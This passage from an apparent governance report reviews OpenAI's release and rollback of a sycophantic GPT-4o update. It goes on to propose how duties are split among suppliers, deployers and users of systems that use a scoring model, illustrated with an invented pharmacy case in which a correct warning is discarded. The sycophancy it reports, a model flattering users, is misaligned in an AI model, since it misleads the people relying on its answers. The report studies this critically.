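OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It changed the model's system prompt within three days of completing the release, then took about another day to restore the previous version. It also promised that behaviour problems could block future releases.

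This account was unusually open. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report after an outage. In comments collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe welcomed the explanation but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

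OpenAI described its findings as an early assessment. It published neither the weights of the signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't check the explanation. Such a comparison requires another training run, whereas a deployer who uses a separate scoring model can replay a recorded choice without that model in seconds. OpenAI did accept that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. Users who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up hadn't decided how much their preference should count.

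### Duties of suppliers, deployers and users

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In most systems with a separate scoring model, the deployer should answer to the user first, because it chose the scorer, set the weights, decided whether to add a hard filter, and is usually the only party that can see the whole exchange. It can reasonably be expected to test the combined system, keep the decision record, and be able to restore an earlier configuration quickly. When something goes wrong, the deployer should explain it to the user and compensate them where the law requires, and can then try to recover the cost from a supplier whose component was at fault. The pharmacy in the invented case also employed people who could have recognised the dangerous answer.

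The supplier knows most about the scoring model, so it should state what the model is for, where it is known to fail and what data it was trained on. It should give each version a permanent identifier, warn customers before changing the model, and keep old versions available so that deployers can replay past choices. A commercial supplier should also investigate disputed scores and correct confirmed faults by a deadline set in the contract. It's reasonable to expect a volunteer who publishes a free model to document it honestly, but not to provide support. Suppliers can't foresee every combination of weights, so they should publish the range they have tested.

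Users can report bad answers, and they are responsible for deliberate misuse, such as trying to get past a safety filter. If they can adjust the weights, they share responsibility for effects that the deployer has clearly explained. They can't be expected to detect a faulty score. The pharmacy's customer asked a sensible question and had no way of knowing that the system had generated a correct warning and discarded it because of a 0.2-point difference in score. After a complaint, the pharmacy should tell the customer this in plain language and say what it has changed.
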